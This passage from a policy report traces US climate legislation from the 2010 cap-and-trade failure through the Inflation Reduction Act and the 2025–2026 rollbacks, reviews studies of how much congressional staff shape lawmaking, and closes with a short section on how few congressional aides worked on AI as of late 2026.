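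Polarisation is the explanation that fits the record best. Skocpol measures it with the League of Conservation Voters' ratings, which score members of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Those figures alone cannot explain the timing, because most of the change came before McCain sponsored his first bill. In 2009 and 2010, cooperating became more dangerous for individual Republicans. McCain faced a primary challenge, LeMieux's patron was fighting one, and Murkowski was about to face one. Both major-party candidates in the 2008 presidential election had supported cap-and-trade, but less than two years later no Republican senator would sponsor it.

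Polarisation also explains why the strategy of winning over business failed. In 1990 and 2003 it was reasonable to think that Republicans would listen to the companies in their states. Dotson said that in 2009 the House staff still assumed that "if you got businesses on, you got Republicans on." They worked hard to satisfy companies and won many over, but few Republicans followed. By 2010 many Republicans had more to fear from primary voters than from utilities. Skocpol and several of her critics agree on this point. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, by the journalist David Roberts, praises her for seeing that the conservative movement's turn to the right was the root of the failure.

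Her remedy has less evidence behind it than her diagnosis. She wanted a broad alliance of unions, churches and community groups, and a law that returned most of the money to citizens in yearly cheques. The cheques would have been far more visible than Coalville's credit, and might have blunted the "cap and tax" attack. But the health care network succeeded by holding Democrats together, and Democrats could pass the health care law alone. A similar network in Indiana and Ohio might have kept a few Democratic senators from wavering on climate. It would have had much less influence over a Republican whose primary voters thought working with John Kerry was treason. A man at a public meeting in South Carolina told Lindsey Graham roughly that.

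## Climate legislation after the 2010 defeat, up to 2026

After the Senate gave up on a carbon cap in July 2010, Congress had little work for aides who knew how to write one. Republicans won the House that November, and the subject disappeared from the agenda.

Several of the aides moved to the EPA. David McIntosh, who had written Lieberman's later bills, went there in 2009 to manage the agency's relations with Congress. Michael Goo, one of the drafters of the House bill, ran its policy office from 2011 to 2013. Joseph Goffman was senior counsel in the air office from late 2009 to early 2017. A trade newspaper called him the "law whisperer" for finding new powers in the old Clean Air Act (Reilly 2021, *Meet the man tasked with carrying out Biden’s air agenda*).

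### The Clean Power Plan

The EPA had found in 2009 that greenhouse gases were dangerous, so it had to regulate them under the open-ended wording of the 1970 Clean Air Act. It used Section 111 of the Act for power plants. Under that section, the EPA sets limits for new plants itself. For existing plants, it issues guidelines, and each state writes a plan to meet them. The guidelines must reflect the "best system of emission reduction" that the agency considers proven, but the Act does not define "system".

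Goffman and his colleagues read the word broadly. Their system had three parts: running coal plants more efficiently, using gas plants more and coal plants less, and building more wind and solar power. Running coal plants more efficiently could cut emissions by only a few percent, so almost all of the reduction was to come from moving production to cleaner plants, which lawyers call generation shifting. The plan aimed to cut the industry's emissions to about 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. States could let companies trade permits, so the plan would have produced something close to cap-and-trade without a vote in Congress.

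The EPA published the Clean Power Plan on 23 October 2015, and some states and companies sued immediately. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the plan before any court had ruled on whether it was legal, a step many people considered very unusual, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Trump administration then persuaded the appeals court to pause the case, so the suspension stayed in force. In June 2019 the EPA repealed the plan and replaced it with a rule that counted only improvements made inside each power plant. By then Andrew Wheeler, a former Republican staff director of the Senate environment committee, was running the EPA, and Goffman, a former Democratic counsel on the same committee, was running the Harvard program.

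On 19 January 2021 the appeals court struck down Wheeler's rule. Goffman celebrated on Twitter and within days was back at the EPA. Although the court did not revive the Clean Power Plan, West Virginia and its allies took the case to the Supreme Court. On 30 June 2022 the justices ruled, six to three, that the EPA could not base a cap on generation shifting. They said any rule that forced the whole country away from coal would need clear authorisation from Congress.

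The majority also noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact such a programme, and cited the 2009 cap-and-trade bills among its examples. The defeat of those bills had therefore become an argument against creating a similar programme by regulation.

The Clean Power Plan never took effect, but the power industry met the plan's 2030 emissions target by about 2019 because gas and renewable power had become cheap. It is therefore hard to say that the court rulings raised emissions much in that decade, though they did limit what later EPA lawyers could try.

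### Universities, lobbying firms and the select committee

Other former aides spent these years outside government. Tim Profeta was still at Duke. Greg Dotson, from Waxman's staff, worked at a liberal think tank and taught law in Oregon, then returned to Congress in 2021 as chief counsel of the Senate environment committee. Mike Carr, formerly senior counsel to the Senate Energy Committee, had written a $25 billion loan programme for makers of advanced cars. Olano reports in *A behind-the-scenes look at how the Inflation Reduction Act came together* that Carr became a lobbyist and worked on what became the 2022 law's credit for clean energy factories. His firm had clients who stood to benefit.

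Democrats won back the House in 2018, and in January 2019 they set up the Select Committee on the Climate Crisis under Kathy Castor of Florida. It could hold hearings and make recommendations but could not approve bills or issue subpoenas. Its staff director, Ana Unruh Cohen, had worked for Edward Markey for years, including on an earlier House climate committee that Republicans closed in 2011. In June 2020 the majority staff published a plan of more than 500 pages that set out the legislation each regular committee would need to pass. Republicans let the select committee lapse when they took over the House in January 2023.

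This was Kingdon's "softening up" on a large scale. How much difference it made is hard to tell, because the plan gathered many bills that other offices had already written.

Senate Democrats formed their own special committee because Republicans refused to join one. Its members included Tina Smith of Minnesota, who had little seniority. According to Inside Climate News' *Behind the Scenes in the Senate, This Scientist Never Gave Up*, the proposals in the committee's 2020 report and in a 2019 bill by Smith had no chance of becoming law at the time, but they became a rough outline for legislation once Joe Biden was president.

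### Why drafters turned to tax credits

Gerry Petrella worked for Senator Chuck Schumer for 15 years, eight of them as policy director. In *Former Schumer aide on IRA behind the scenes* (Dumain, 2023), Petrella says that Democrats had been through "the wars over cap and trade" and had come to prefer incentives to a "punitive approach". Schumer argued for large clean energy investments in a 2018 newspaper article, and his staff started planning for a Democratic majority at about that time. A tax credit gives companies or households a visible benefit and spreads the cost over all taxpayers. A carbon price imposes a visible cost and spreads the benefits widely, which had made it easy to attack in 2009.

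In 2021, Democrats had 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and no Republican would support a climate bill, so they had to use budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. It then takes 60 votes to keep the provision. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions violate the rule.

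Under reconciliation, Democrats could not order utilities to use clean power, as Smith's 2019 bill would have done. A carbon tax would probably have qualified because it raises a lot of money, so reconciliation does not explain why they dropped the carbon price.

Smith's staff and others rewrote that order as a system of payments, the Clean Electricity Performance Program. In the House text, a utility that raised its share of clean power by at least four percentage points in a year would get $150 for each megawatt-hour of the increase beyond the first 1.5 points. A utility that fell short would pay $40 for each missing megawatt-hour. Take a utility that sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. If it went from 40% clean power to 44%, it would receive

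10,000,000 × (4% − 1.5%) × $150 = $37.5 million.

If it reached only 41%, it would owe

10,000,000 × (4% − 1%) × $40 = $12 million.

The programme's incentive is much like a mandate's, but every part of it transfers money to or from the federal government. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote the party needed, objected to the penalties, and the programme had been dropped by the end of October 2021.

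Aides tied the size of the credits to other policy goals. A large solar farm gets back 30% of its cost if the builder pays prevailing wages and trains apprentices, and only 6% otherwise. It can earn more by using American steel and equipment. According to Dumain's interview, these conditions were hard to get through. Staff wrote memos on them, rehearsed, and then reviewed every line with the parliamentarian and Republican aides.

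### Older bills in the 2022 law

This led to the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, little of which was completely new. The law created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

| Part of the 2022 law | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Credits for wind and solar farms | Existing credits, the oldest from 1978, that Congress kept extending |
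| Credits for any carbon-free power plant, from 2025 | A 2013 draft by Max Baucus's Finance Committee staff, then bills by Ron Wyden of Oregon |
| Larger credit for capturing carbon | A 2008 credit that Congress had expanded in 2018 |
| Credits for home efficiency and vehicle chargers | Credits that had expired at the end of 2021 |
| Credit for making solar, wind and battery parts | Jon Ossoff's 2021 bill on solar factories |
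| Fee on methane leaks from oil and gas | A 2021 bill by Sheldon Whitehouse and others |
| $27 billion fund for clean energy lending | A series of "green bank" bills, and a clean energy bank in the 2009 House bill |

Most of these had also been in the Build Back Better Act, a bill of about $2 trillion that the House passed in November 2021 with roughly $555 billion for climate. The existing credits helped the drafters because tax lawyers, investors and the Treasury already knew how they worked.

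### From Manchin's refusal to the deal

On 19 December 2021, Manchin announced that he could not vote for Build Back Better. Pete Wyckoff, Smith's chief energy adviser, was one of the aides who kept working on it. Wyckoff was a forest ecologist who had taught for 15 years at a small campus in western Minnesota. Like Leonard Weiss, he first came to the Senate on a one-year fellowship for scientists. Smith started calling the staff who would not accept that the bill was dead the Never Give Up Caucus, and named Wyckoff its founding member.

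When a provision was cut, Wyckoff looked for something Manchin might accept that would reduce emissions by a similar amount, such as programmes for heavy industry and more money for grants and loans. Smith also credits Wyckoff with helping to secure "direct pay", which lets cities, charities and others that owe no tax receive the value of a credit as cash. Camila Thorndike, an aide to Bernie Sanders, wanted the same for low-income households buying solar panels. She organised other offices to get their senators to sign a letter, and the provision made it into a Senate draft but not the law.

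Inside Climate News based its account largely on Wyckoff and his admirers, but Wyckoff himself says aides to Schumer and Biden were steering the effort, and that Adrian Deveny of Schumer's office often took the lead. Schumer's staff had computer models that estimated how each change to the bill would affect national emissions. Schumer kept asking whether the bill would still cut emissions to more than 40% below the 2005 level by 2030, and Petrella remembers watching the estimate move between 38% and 42%.

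By the summer of 2022 Schumer and Manchin were negotiating a smaller bill with a few aides. On 13 July the government reported inflation of 9.1%. The next day Manchin's staff told Petrella that their boss would support only the health care measures if the Senate had to act before its August recess. Petrella held a video call with at least 100 aides so that they would not learn the news from the press. Some cried. Staff on the Senate environment committee had already begun drafting the announcement of a deal.

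The Washington Post's *The two-week scramble that saved Democrats' climate agenda* (2022) gives a day-by-day account of what happened next. Smith and at least five other senators worked with their aides to find people Manchin might listen to. Some enlisted Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary who had been warning about inflation for a year, and others approached Bill Gates. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked company executives to call. On the morning of Monday 18 July, Manchin's staff brought Schumer's staff a new offer. That afternoon the two senators met in a basement room of the Capitol and agreed to try again.

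They announced the deal on Wednesday 27 July. Inside Climate News gives the date as 22 July, but the Post's account appeared three days after the announcement. Few people had known about the deal beforehand. Wyckoff had drinks with other aides that month and learned only later that a few of them had been keeping it secret.

Nine days, normally far too short for a law with some $370 billion of energy and climate spending, was enough because aides had been working on the text for a year and a half and the two sides were already close on 14 July. This earlier work was the staff's main contribution, and Manchin's aides took part in it. Bravender (2025) reports in *Former Biden, Manchin aide joins Dem think tank* that Luke Bassett helped draft the law for Manchin and then went to the Treasury to implement it. Much less has come out about the work of Manchin's aides than about that of Schumer's,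 although Manchin's aides must have known better than anyone what he would accept.

The senators made the decisions that mattered most. Manchin alone decided to withdraw and later to return, and he alone set the limit on the bill's spending. He insisted on new offshore oil and gas leasing and a promise of faster pipeline permits, provisions Schumer said he would never have included himself. An analysis showing that the package would raise $739 billion and cut the deficit by about $300 billion helped ease Manchin's concerns about inflation. It is unclear whether the lobbying made any difference. A friend of Manchin's told the Post that he knew of no one who had "substantially moved" Manchin. Petrella, asked a year later why Manchin returned, said only that everyone wanted an American energy policy.

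The Senate passed the bill on 7 August by 51 votes to 50. Schumer thanked the aides standing at the back of the chamber and told them the bill would change America "for decades."

### The 2025 tax law

Some of it lasted less than three years. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, and on 4 July 2025 President Trump signed a tax law that cut many of the credits. Republicans had passed this law through reconciliation too, and the Senate vote was again 51 to 50.

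By then Petrella was at Microsoft, Wyckoff was working for Minnesota's governor, and Manchin had retired. Their presence would have made little difference, since Democrats had no votes to trade.

Supporters of the 2022 law had expected its factories and power plants to protect it, because many were in Republican districts. Danielle Deiseroth, a pollster quoted by Olano, compared the law to Obama's health care law, which had become harder to repeal as people came to rely on it. The prediction was about half right. The Congressional Research Service compares forecasts of what full repeal would have saved between 2026 and 2033 with forecasts for the changes Congress made. Full repeal of the electricity and carbon capture provisions would have saved about $275 billion, and the changes save about $142 billion. For factories, the figures are $101 billion and $49 billion. The comparison is rough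 because the forecasters changed their methods between 2023 and 2025. They now expect the limits on one credit to save more than they once thought the whole credit would cost.

Credits for individual buyers did worst. Congress ended all three for electric vehicles, which saves about $190 billion by 2034. Nearly half a million people had claimed the credit for new vehicles in 2023, but they had already received the money and had no reason to defend the credit for future buyers. Credits for carbon capture, nuclear power and farm-based fuels had Republican supporters and survived or grew. Coal producers gained a credit when Congress added coal for steelmaking to the credit for clean energy parts.

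### The EPA's reversals in 2026

On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public. It also repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*. The agency relied on legal arguments rather than disputing the science, according to Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. Its main argument was that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate emissions for their effect on the global climate.

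This is more serious than repealing a standard, which a later administration can replace. If the courts accept the EPA's reading, Congress would have to pass a new law before a later administration could write a new standard. Massachusetts, California and other states have sued.

Democratic aides had tried to guard against this in 2022. The Inflation Reduction Act added several grant programmes to the Clean Air Act, whose text lists carbon dioxide and five other greenhouse gases as air pollutants. Dotson, who worked on the Inflation Reduction Act, has argued that this confirms the EPA's authority. But the definition applies only to those programmes, and reconciliation would not have allowed a plain statement that the EPA must regulate carbon. The definition gives the states' lawyers an extra argument, but probably not a decisive one.

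The Biden administration had responded to the 2022 Supreme Court ruling with a 2024 rule for power plants based on equipment at the plant itself, mainly carbon capture. On 14 September 2026 the EPA signed a partial repeal of that rule and a proposal to withdraw both its findings on power plants and the remaining limits, according to the EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the repeal, estimates that it could add 7.5 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide by 2047.

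Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damage under state law, in a case the Supreme Court heard on 5 October 2026. The Justice Department is supporting the companies, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA, not state courts, the main regulator of greenhouse gas emissions (Chemnick, 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*). This argument is awkward for the administration because the EPA denies having any power to regulate those emissions.

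### What survives in December 2026

The table shows the status of the main tax credits. The details on vehicles, homes and fuels come from the second part of the Congressional Research Service's paper.

| Credit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms begun before 2025 | Unchanged |
| Later wind and solar farms | Only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or the farm produces power before 2028 |
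| New nuclear and other carbon-free plants | Full credit if construction begins before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with about 40% more for carbon that companies reuse |
| Solar, wind and battery parts | Kept, but wind parts lose it sooner |
| Clean fuels | Extended by two years, to the end of 2029 |
| Hydrogen | Construction must begin before 2028, five years earlier than under the 2022 law |
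| Electric vehicles | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended in December 2025 |
| Vehicle chargers and efficient new homes | Ended in June 2026 |

Almost all of the remaining credits also carry new restrictions on companies with ties to certain foreign governments, mainly China's. The 2025 law kept the methane fee in the statute but postponed it until 2034.

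The limits on power plants that the EPA has only proposed to repeal are still in force. Lawsuits over both repeals were undecided on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). The EPA has also delayed deadlines for cutting methane from oil and gas, and Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal* reports that appeals judges sounded doubtful about how it had done so. Neither the Clean Air Act nor the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling that it covers greenhouse gases has changed.

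Some of the work has moved to the states. Wyckoff left Washington in early 2023, after Democrats lost the House, to help carry out a Minnesota law that requires carbon-free electricity by 2040. A colleague joked that he was "chasing blue", going wherever Democrats were in control.

### How easily each kind of law can be undone

Undoing a regulation takes the fewest people. An agency can reverse its own rule without a vote in Congress if it publishes a proposal, answers comments and defends the result in court. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding, which had stood for sixteen years, a little over six months after proposing to do so. Lawsuits take longer, but those over the Clean Power Plan helped its opponents more than its supporters, because the Supreme Court suspended the plan during the case.

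A spending law passed through reconciliation can be cut the same way once the other party controls both chambers and the presidency. The projects it has already paid for usually last, since wind farms keep running after Congress ends the credit for new ones. A spending law therefore achieves most if the money goes out early, but the 2022 law scheduled much of its spending to run into the 2030s.

Title IV of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, which covers acid rain, is the only national tradable-permit law for air pollution that Congress has passed, and it is still in force after 36 years. Repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, and no one has seriously tried. Repeal would gain little, because the cap has cost little to meet and power plants now emit far less than it allows. But under Title IV an allowance is not a property right, so utilities had no claim to compensation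 when later EPA rules made their allowances nearly worthless.

A carbon cap would have been a far more tempting target for repeal. Australia began charging large polluters for carbon permits in July 2012. The opposition won the next election after promising to "axe the tax", and Parliament repealed the scheme in July 2014. In the United States, the 60-vote rule kept the 2009 bill from passing, but if the bill had become law, the same rule would have protected most of it from repeal. Congress might still have used reconciliation to repeal the parts that raised or spent money, including the permit auctions. The 2022 law lacked the rule's protection because its drafters had to use reconciliation to pass it.

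## How much difference experienced staff make

Long-serving aides helped write the 1978 law on nuclear exports, the acid rain programme, Nunn-Lugar and the 2022 climate law, but those laws did not necessarily pass because of them. Experienced aides also worked on bills and treaties that failed, as Joseph Goffman did on the Lieberman-Warner climate bill and Edward Levine on the test ban.

### Why the stories mislead

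Historians usually start with a law that passed and then look for the people behind it. Suppose 200 aides each spend fifteen years on a neglected danger, and one in twenty gets a major law passed through luck alone. Those ten aides' stories will seem to prove that patience works, because the other 190 will have little to tell an interviewer.

These accounts come from people who took part in the events. Leonard Weiss is the main source on how the 1978 Act got through the Senate. Chuck Ludlam, another Senate aide, told the Senate Historical Office that a theme of his oral history was "the crucial role of staff". He had a fair reason to stress this, since most oral histories probably concentrate on the officeholders. Some aides err the other way and give their bosses all the credit. The dispute over who deserves credit for the 1991 Act shows how hard it is to correct for either habit.

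The hardest problem in measuring the effect of experienced staff is that able members attract able staff. A senator with a safe seat and a good committee can choose among the best applicants and keep them for years. Able aides also choose their bosses, as Weiss chose John Glenn. The Batten School's *Improving Expertise of Congressional Staff* reports that aides were less likely to apply for training when their bosses were at risk of losing their seats. So when an office has both expert staff and a long list of laws, the member's own strength may explain both.

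Researchers have studied how much difference experienced staff make by looking at what happens when an office's staff changes. Randomly assigning aides to members would answer the question conclusively, but no member would agree to it.

### Professionals and entrepreneurs

What they can find depends on the kind of work an aide does. In 1971 the political scientist David Price, a former Senate aide who later spent more than thirty years in the House, distinguished two kinds of committee staff, both of which he had seen at work. Professionals give members neutral, expert analysis and let them set the goals. Entrepreneurs look for problems, develop proposals and find a member to sponsor them. According to Buell's review *Who Makes the Laws?* (1974), Price's book on the subject consists mostly of case histories of 13 bills that went through three Senate committees in 1965 and 1966.

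Weiss and Leon Billings were entrepreneurs, while Levine was closer to a professional when he assessed treaties for the Intelligence Committee. Researchers can count the bills that entrepreneurs leave behind, but a professional's best work may be persuading a senator not to propose a bad clause, which no database records.

### Veteran aides and their members' bills

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) studied the personal staff of House members from 1997 to 2013 in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*. They measured success by the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which two of them had helped to devise. Members earn credit for the bills they sponsor, and earn more for bills that get further or matter more. The average score in each two-year Congress is 1, and an extra point is roughly equivalent to getting one more major bill into law.

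For most members, an experienced staff made little difference. Five more years of combined experience among a member's legislative aides went with a score about 3% higher, a gain small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.11). Hiring more legislative aides, or spending more on them, had no detectable effect either. But three groups did better:

| Members | Five more years of experience | Change in score |
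|---|---|---|
| Committee chairs | Across all legislative aides | +14% |
| First-term members | Across all legislative aides | +11% |
| All members | In the single most experienced aide | +17% |

The last result suggests that one veteran is worth more than several aides with a few years each. The gain is still modest for members who don't chair a committee. For them, five more years of experience in the top aide is worth about 0.11 points per Congress, so gaining the equivalent of one major law would take nine Congresses, or 18 years. For a chair, three more years is worth a full point in a single Congress. This fits the cases of Sam Nunn and Henry Waxman, who chaired committees and had veteran aides.

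Crosson and colleagues mostly compared each member with the same member at other times. They say this "fully counters" the objection that keen lawmakers simply keep better staff. It helps a good deal, but a member who decides to get serious about a subject may hire a veteran that year and might have passed more bills anyway. The researchers also had to compare first-term members with one another, since they had no earlier terms to use. Their example of a successful newcomer with a veteran aide is Matt Salmon, an Arizona Republican elected in 2012, but he had already served three terms in the House in the 1990s.

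Volden and Wiseman, who helped devise the score, later wrote in The Hill that "the research is clear" and that investing in experienced legislative staff is well worthwhile. Their results support this claim for chairs, newcomers and offices with one very experienced staffer, but not for Congress as a whole.

The score also leaves out much of what arms control and climate aides did. Nunn would have earned no credit for Nunn-Lugar, because it was an amendment to someone else's bill. Treaties and stopping a bill don't count either, so the score would miss most of what Richard Perle did for Henry Jackson and Andrew Wheeler did for James Inhofe.

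### Aides who change offices

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) examined whether members who had employed the same aide became more alike, using data on the Congresses from 1997 to 2010. They linked two House members if a senior aide had worked for both within about six years. Their model estimates ρ, the amount a member's score rises when the average score of the linked members rises by one point. If aides carry nothing from office to office, ρ should be zero.

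For legislative effectiveness and senior aides, ρ was 0.043. The effect is statistically significant but very small, given that scores in these years ran from 0 to nearly 19. When policy aides, who advise on particular subjects, were included, it became too small to detect. For voting records, senior aides alone had no visible effect, but with policy aides included ρ was 0.028. That makes some sense, since policy aides are the ones who brief members on hundreds of obscure votes.

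Members might also hire from offices that already resemble their own. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan ran the same test on moves that had not happened yet. An aide who will change offices in two years cannot have influenced the new boss yet, so ρ should be zero if aides cause the similarity. Over the whole period it was 0.027, too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the main result. But in the 2003–04 Congress it was 0.215, and that Congress also had the strongest result for real moves, at 0.193. So in the Congress that contributes most to the finding, members were just as similar before they shared an aide as after. Montgomery and Nyhan advise caution about reading the result as cause and effect.

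The most recent large study gives staff a much bigger role. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, followed about 15,000 personal aides in the House from 2016 to 2022, some 2,800 of whom changed offices. They treat an office's output in each quarter as a sum:

bills = the member's contribution + the contributions of all the aides + a general effect for that quarter.

If output falls in the office an aide leaves and rises in the one the aide joins, the model attributes the change to the aide. With enough moves, it can separate the effect of aides from that of members. Kao and Ji conclude that staff account for about 40% of the gap between high-output and low-output offices. If one office produces 20 bills a quarter and another produces 10, differences in staff explain about four of the ten extra bills.

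The effect appears in the new office in the quarter when the aide arrives and disappears from the old office in the quarter when the aide leaves. Output did not change before the moves, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from already improving offices hiring good people. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier studies provide.

But the outcome is a weak measure of lawmaking. The researchers counted bills that a member backed from the day of introduction, as an original co-sponsor. An average office had about 16 a quarter, or roughly 130 in a two-year Congress. House members typically introduce only around 20 bills of their own, so most of the 130 must be colleagues' bills that the office agreed to support. For a score that gives important bills more weight, estimates of the staff's share range from 14% to about 60% depending on the method, and the lowest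 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Kao and Ji also found no detectable benefit from an aide's years in Congress, although their estimate is imprecise. Members, however, roughly doubled their output over ten terms. The more productive aides tended to leave sooner. Since the average aide stayed just over two years, the data contain few careers as long as Weiss's. Still, the result suggests that aides differ greatly in ability and that time in the job explains little of the difference. Veterans may owe part of the advantage that Crosson and colleagues found to members being more likely to keep good aides.

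### Committee staff and the abolition of 1995

All three studies leave out committee staff, who did much of the work on arms control and climate. Montgomery and Nyhan explain that their records usually did not show which party a committee aide worked for.

*The Institution's Knowledge* (Ommundsen, 2023) is an exception. It found that Senate committees whose staff had more years of experience on average were more effective at producing legislation. Of these studies, it comes closest to describing careers like those of Billings and Levine. But it is uncertain whether experienced staff made the committees more effective, because staff may also stay longer on committees that regularly pass bills, where the work is more rewarding.

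A better test comes from 1995, when the new Republican majority banned groups of House members from pooling their office money to hire shared specialists. One such group was the Arms Control and Foreign Policy Caucus. The members who led these groups lost staff involuntarily and, according to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, became less effective than comparable members of their own party. Because the ban applied to strong and weak members alike, the tendency of able members to attract able staff can't easily explain the result. But the leaders lost experienced staff and had fewer staff overall, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. Leaders of well-known groups may also have lost some standing.

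### What lobbying clients pay for

Lobbying revenue is another measure of what aides are worth. Many aides leave Congress to become lobbyists, and their clients could be paying for their knowledge or their contacts. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by looking at former Senate aides whose old boss left the Senate, which cost them a contact but none of their knowledge. Their revenue fell by 24% on average, immediately and permanently, and it fell further when the senator had been more senior. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found the same drop after unexpected departures, so lobbyists were not just winding down along with an ageing senator.

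Knowledge may still account for much of the other 76%, but so may contacts with other senators and their staff. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) looked at lobbyists in general and found evidence of both. When a politician moved to a new committee, the lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up the new subject, which an expert would have little reason to do. But politicians of both parties also listened to a group of specialists. Connections earned a more consistent premium than expertise. An earlier version of the study measured connections by campaign donations, so the result applies only loosely to former aides.

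Both studies measure what companies will pay for, which may not be what makes a good law. Levine, who stayed in the Senate for 35 years, would not appear in either. But contacts matter inside Congress too. The Kerry-Graham climate talks began because one aide knew what another aide's senator would accept. If much of an aide's value comes from such relationships, that value will shrink when the aide's boss or colleagues leave, however much the aide knows.

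None of these researchers recorded which of Price's two types an aide belonged to. The outcomes they chose make entrepreneurs easier to detect.

| Study | What it measures | Professionals | Entrepreneurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosson and colleagues | Progress of the member's own bills | Only if their advice helps a bill advance | Yes, if the boss sponsors the bill |
| Montgomery and Nyhan | Similarity between members who shared an aide | Partly, through advice on votes | Yes, if they take their methods or causes with them |
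| Kao and Ji | Number of bills an office backs from the start | Hardly at all | Yes, including those whose bills go nowhere |
| Ommundsen | A committee's legislative output | Yes, but mixed with entrepreneurs | Yes, but mixed with professionals |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Which lobbyists work on which subjects | Their nearest equivalent, experts heard by both parties | No |

### "Unelected representatives"

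If aides have this much influence, voters might reasonably object. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Malbin called them "unelected representatives". By then, members' personal staffs had grown fivefold since the Second World War. Malbin argued that ambitious aides generate bills and hearings that members have to deal with, and that members who negotiate through staff stop deliberating with one another. He accepted that Congress could no longer function without staff.

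Some of the most skilful staff work in arms control and climate policy supports his objection. In 1978 a staff manoeuvre kept the nuclear export bill out of conference, and in 2010 staff planned to win Susan Collins's vote with borrowed text. Neither effort helped other members understand what they were voting on.

Aides may also be wrong about what voters want. In a 2016 survey, published in 2019, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional aides to estimate their constituents' support for five policies, including limits on carbon dioxide. The aides' answers were often far from estimates based on large opinion polls. The average aide thought that only a minority of constituents favoured carbon limits, when a majority did. Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them, and those with more contact with business groups made larger mistakes.

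Only 101 aides answered, about one in ten of those invited, and they may not be typical. Aides also have some reason to discount polls, because people who favour limiting carbon in a survey may turn against a bill that raises their electricity costs. But the question was about public opinion, not reactions to a particular bill. An aide who believes that voters oppose carbon limits will advise caution even where voters would allow more. That mistake is more likely to go uncorrected if no organised public is pressing the senator, which Theda Skocpol argued was the case with the 2010 bill.

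The usual reply to Malbin is that members hire aides, set their pay and can overrule or dismiss them at any time. Al Gore overruled Tom Grumbly about holding a climate hearing, and Glenn stopped Weiss from speaking freely to CBS. John Kingdon noticed in the 1970s that members' votes closely matched their aides' views, but he attributed this mainly to members hiring people who agreed with them. In a later edition of his book, he acknowledged that staff influence might have grown.

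Kao and Ji offer some support for the reply. They estimate that members account for about 70% of the differences between offices on the usual left-right scale. On a second scale, which captures disputes that do not follow the main party divide, staff account for 78%. Both figures are shaky, because the left-right estimates for Democrats do not match how those members vote, and political scientists disagree about what the second scale measures. But the pattern is plausible, because members have firm opinions on the subjects that divide the parties, and voters watch how they handle those subjects.

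Nuclear export rules and the definition of an air pollutant get much less attention, and a member's power to overrule an aide on such subjects is weaker in practice. Glenn silenced Weiss in 1979 because the White House had called to complain. Few people call to complain about the wording of a technical clause, so a member may never learn that there was a choice to make.

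## AI risk work by congressional staff up to December 2026

Very few people in Congress work on AI full time. Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (2026) that, as of October 2026, no aide hired directly by a House member appeared to do so. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow who would apparently be the first, joining his personal staff for the Congress that opens in January 2027. Moran said other offices have a designated person for AI, but "it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle."

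Aides have often come to AI through another subject. Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023) included Hallie Coyne, who handled military legislation for Representative Rob Wittman and had helped write a bill on autonomous systems, and Landon Heid, who covered technology competition with China for a House select committee. By 2026 some aides were being assigned AI with little guidance. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff on AI, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that people come to him because "my boss wants to do something on AI", and that the boss has told them nothing else.

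Most of the technical knowledge in Congress comes from committee staff. They prepare briefings for the committee's members, and each member's personal aides then interpret the material and fit it to the member's priorities. Moran does not sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills. He does sit on the select committee on China, which has technology specialists but cannot send a bill to the floor. His new fellow will partly make up for this, though fellowships are usually temporary. Leonard Weiss and Pete Wyckoff both came to the Senate on one-year fellowships and stayed much longer, but each had a senator who kept him on.

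In November the Democrats won both chambers. The majority party hires most committee staff, so from January Democrats will choose most of the few AI specialists in Congress. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and some of his aides will lose their jobs or move to minority posts. After the House changed hands in 2007, committee counsels were very new to their posts, and many of the people handling AI bills in the spring of 2027 will probably be new to theirs.

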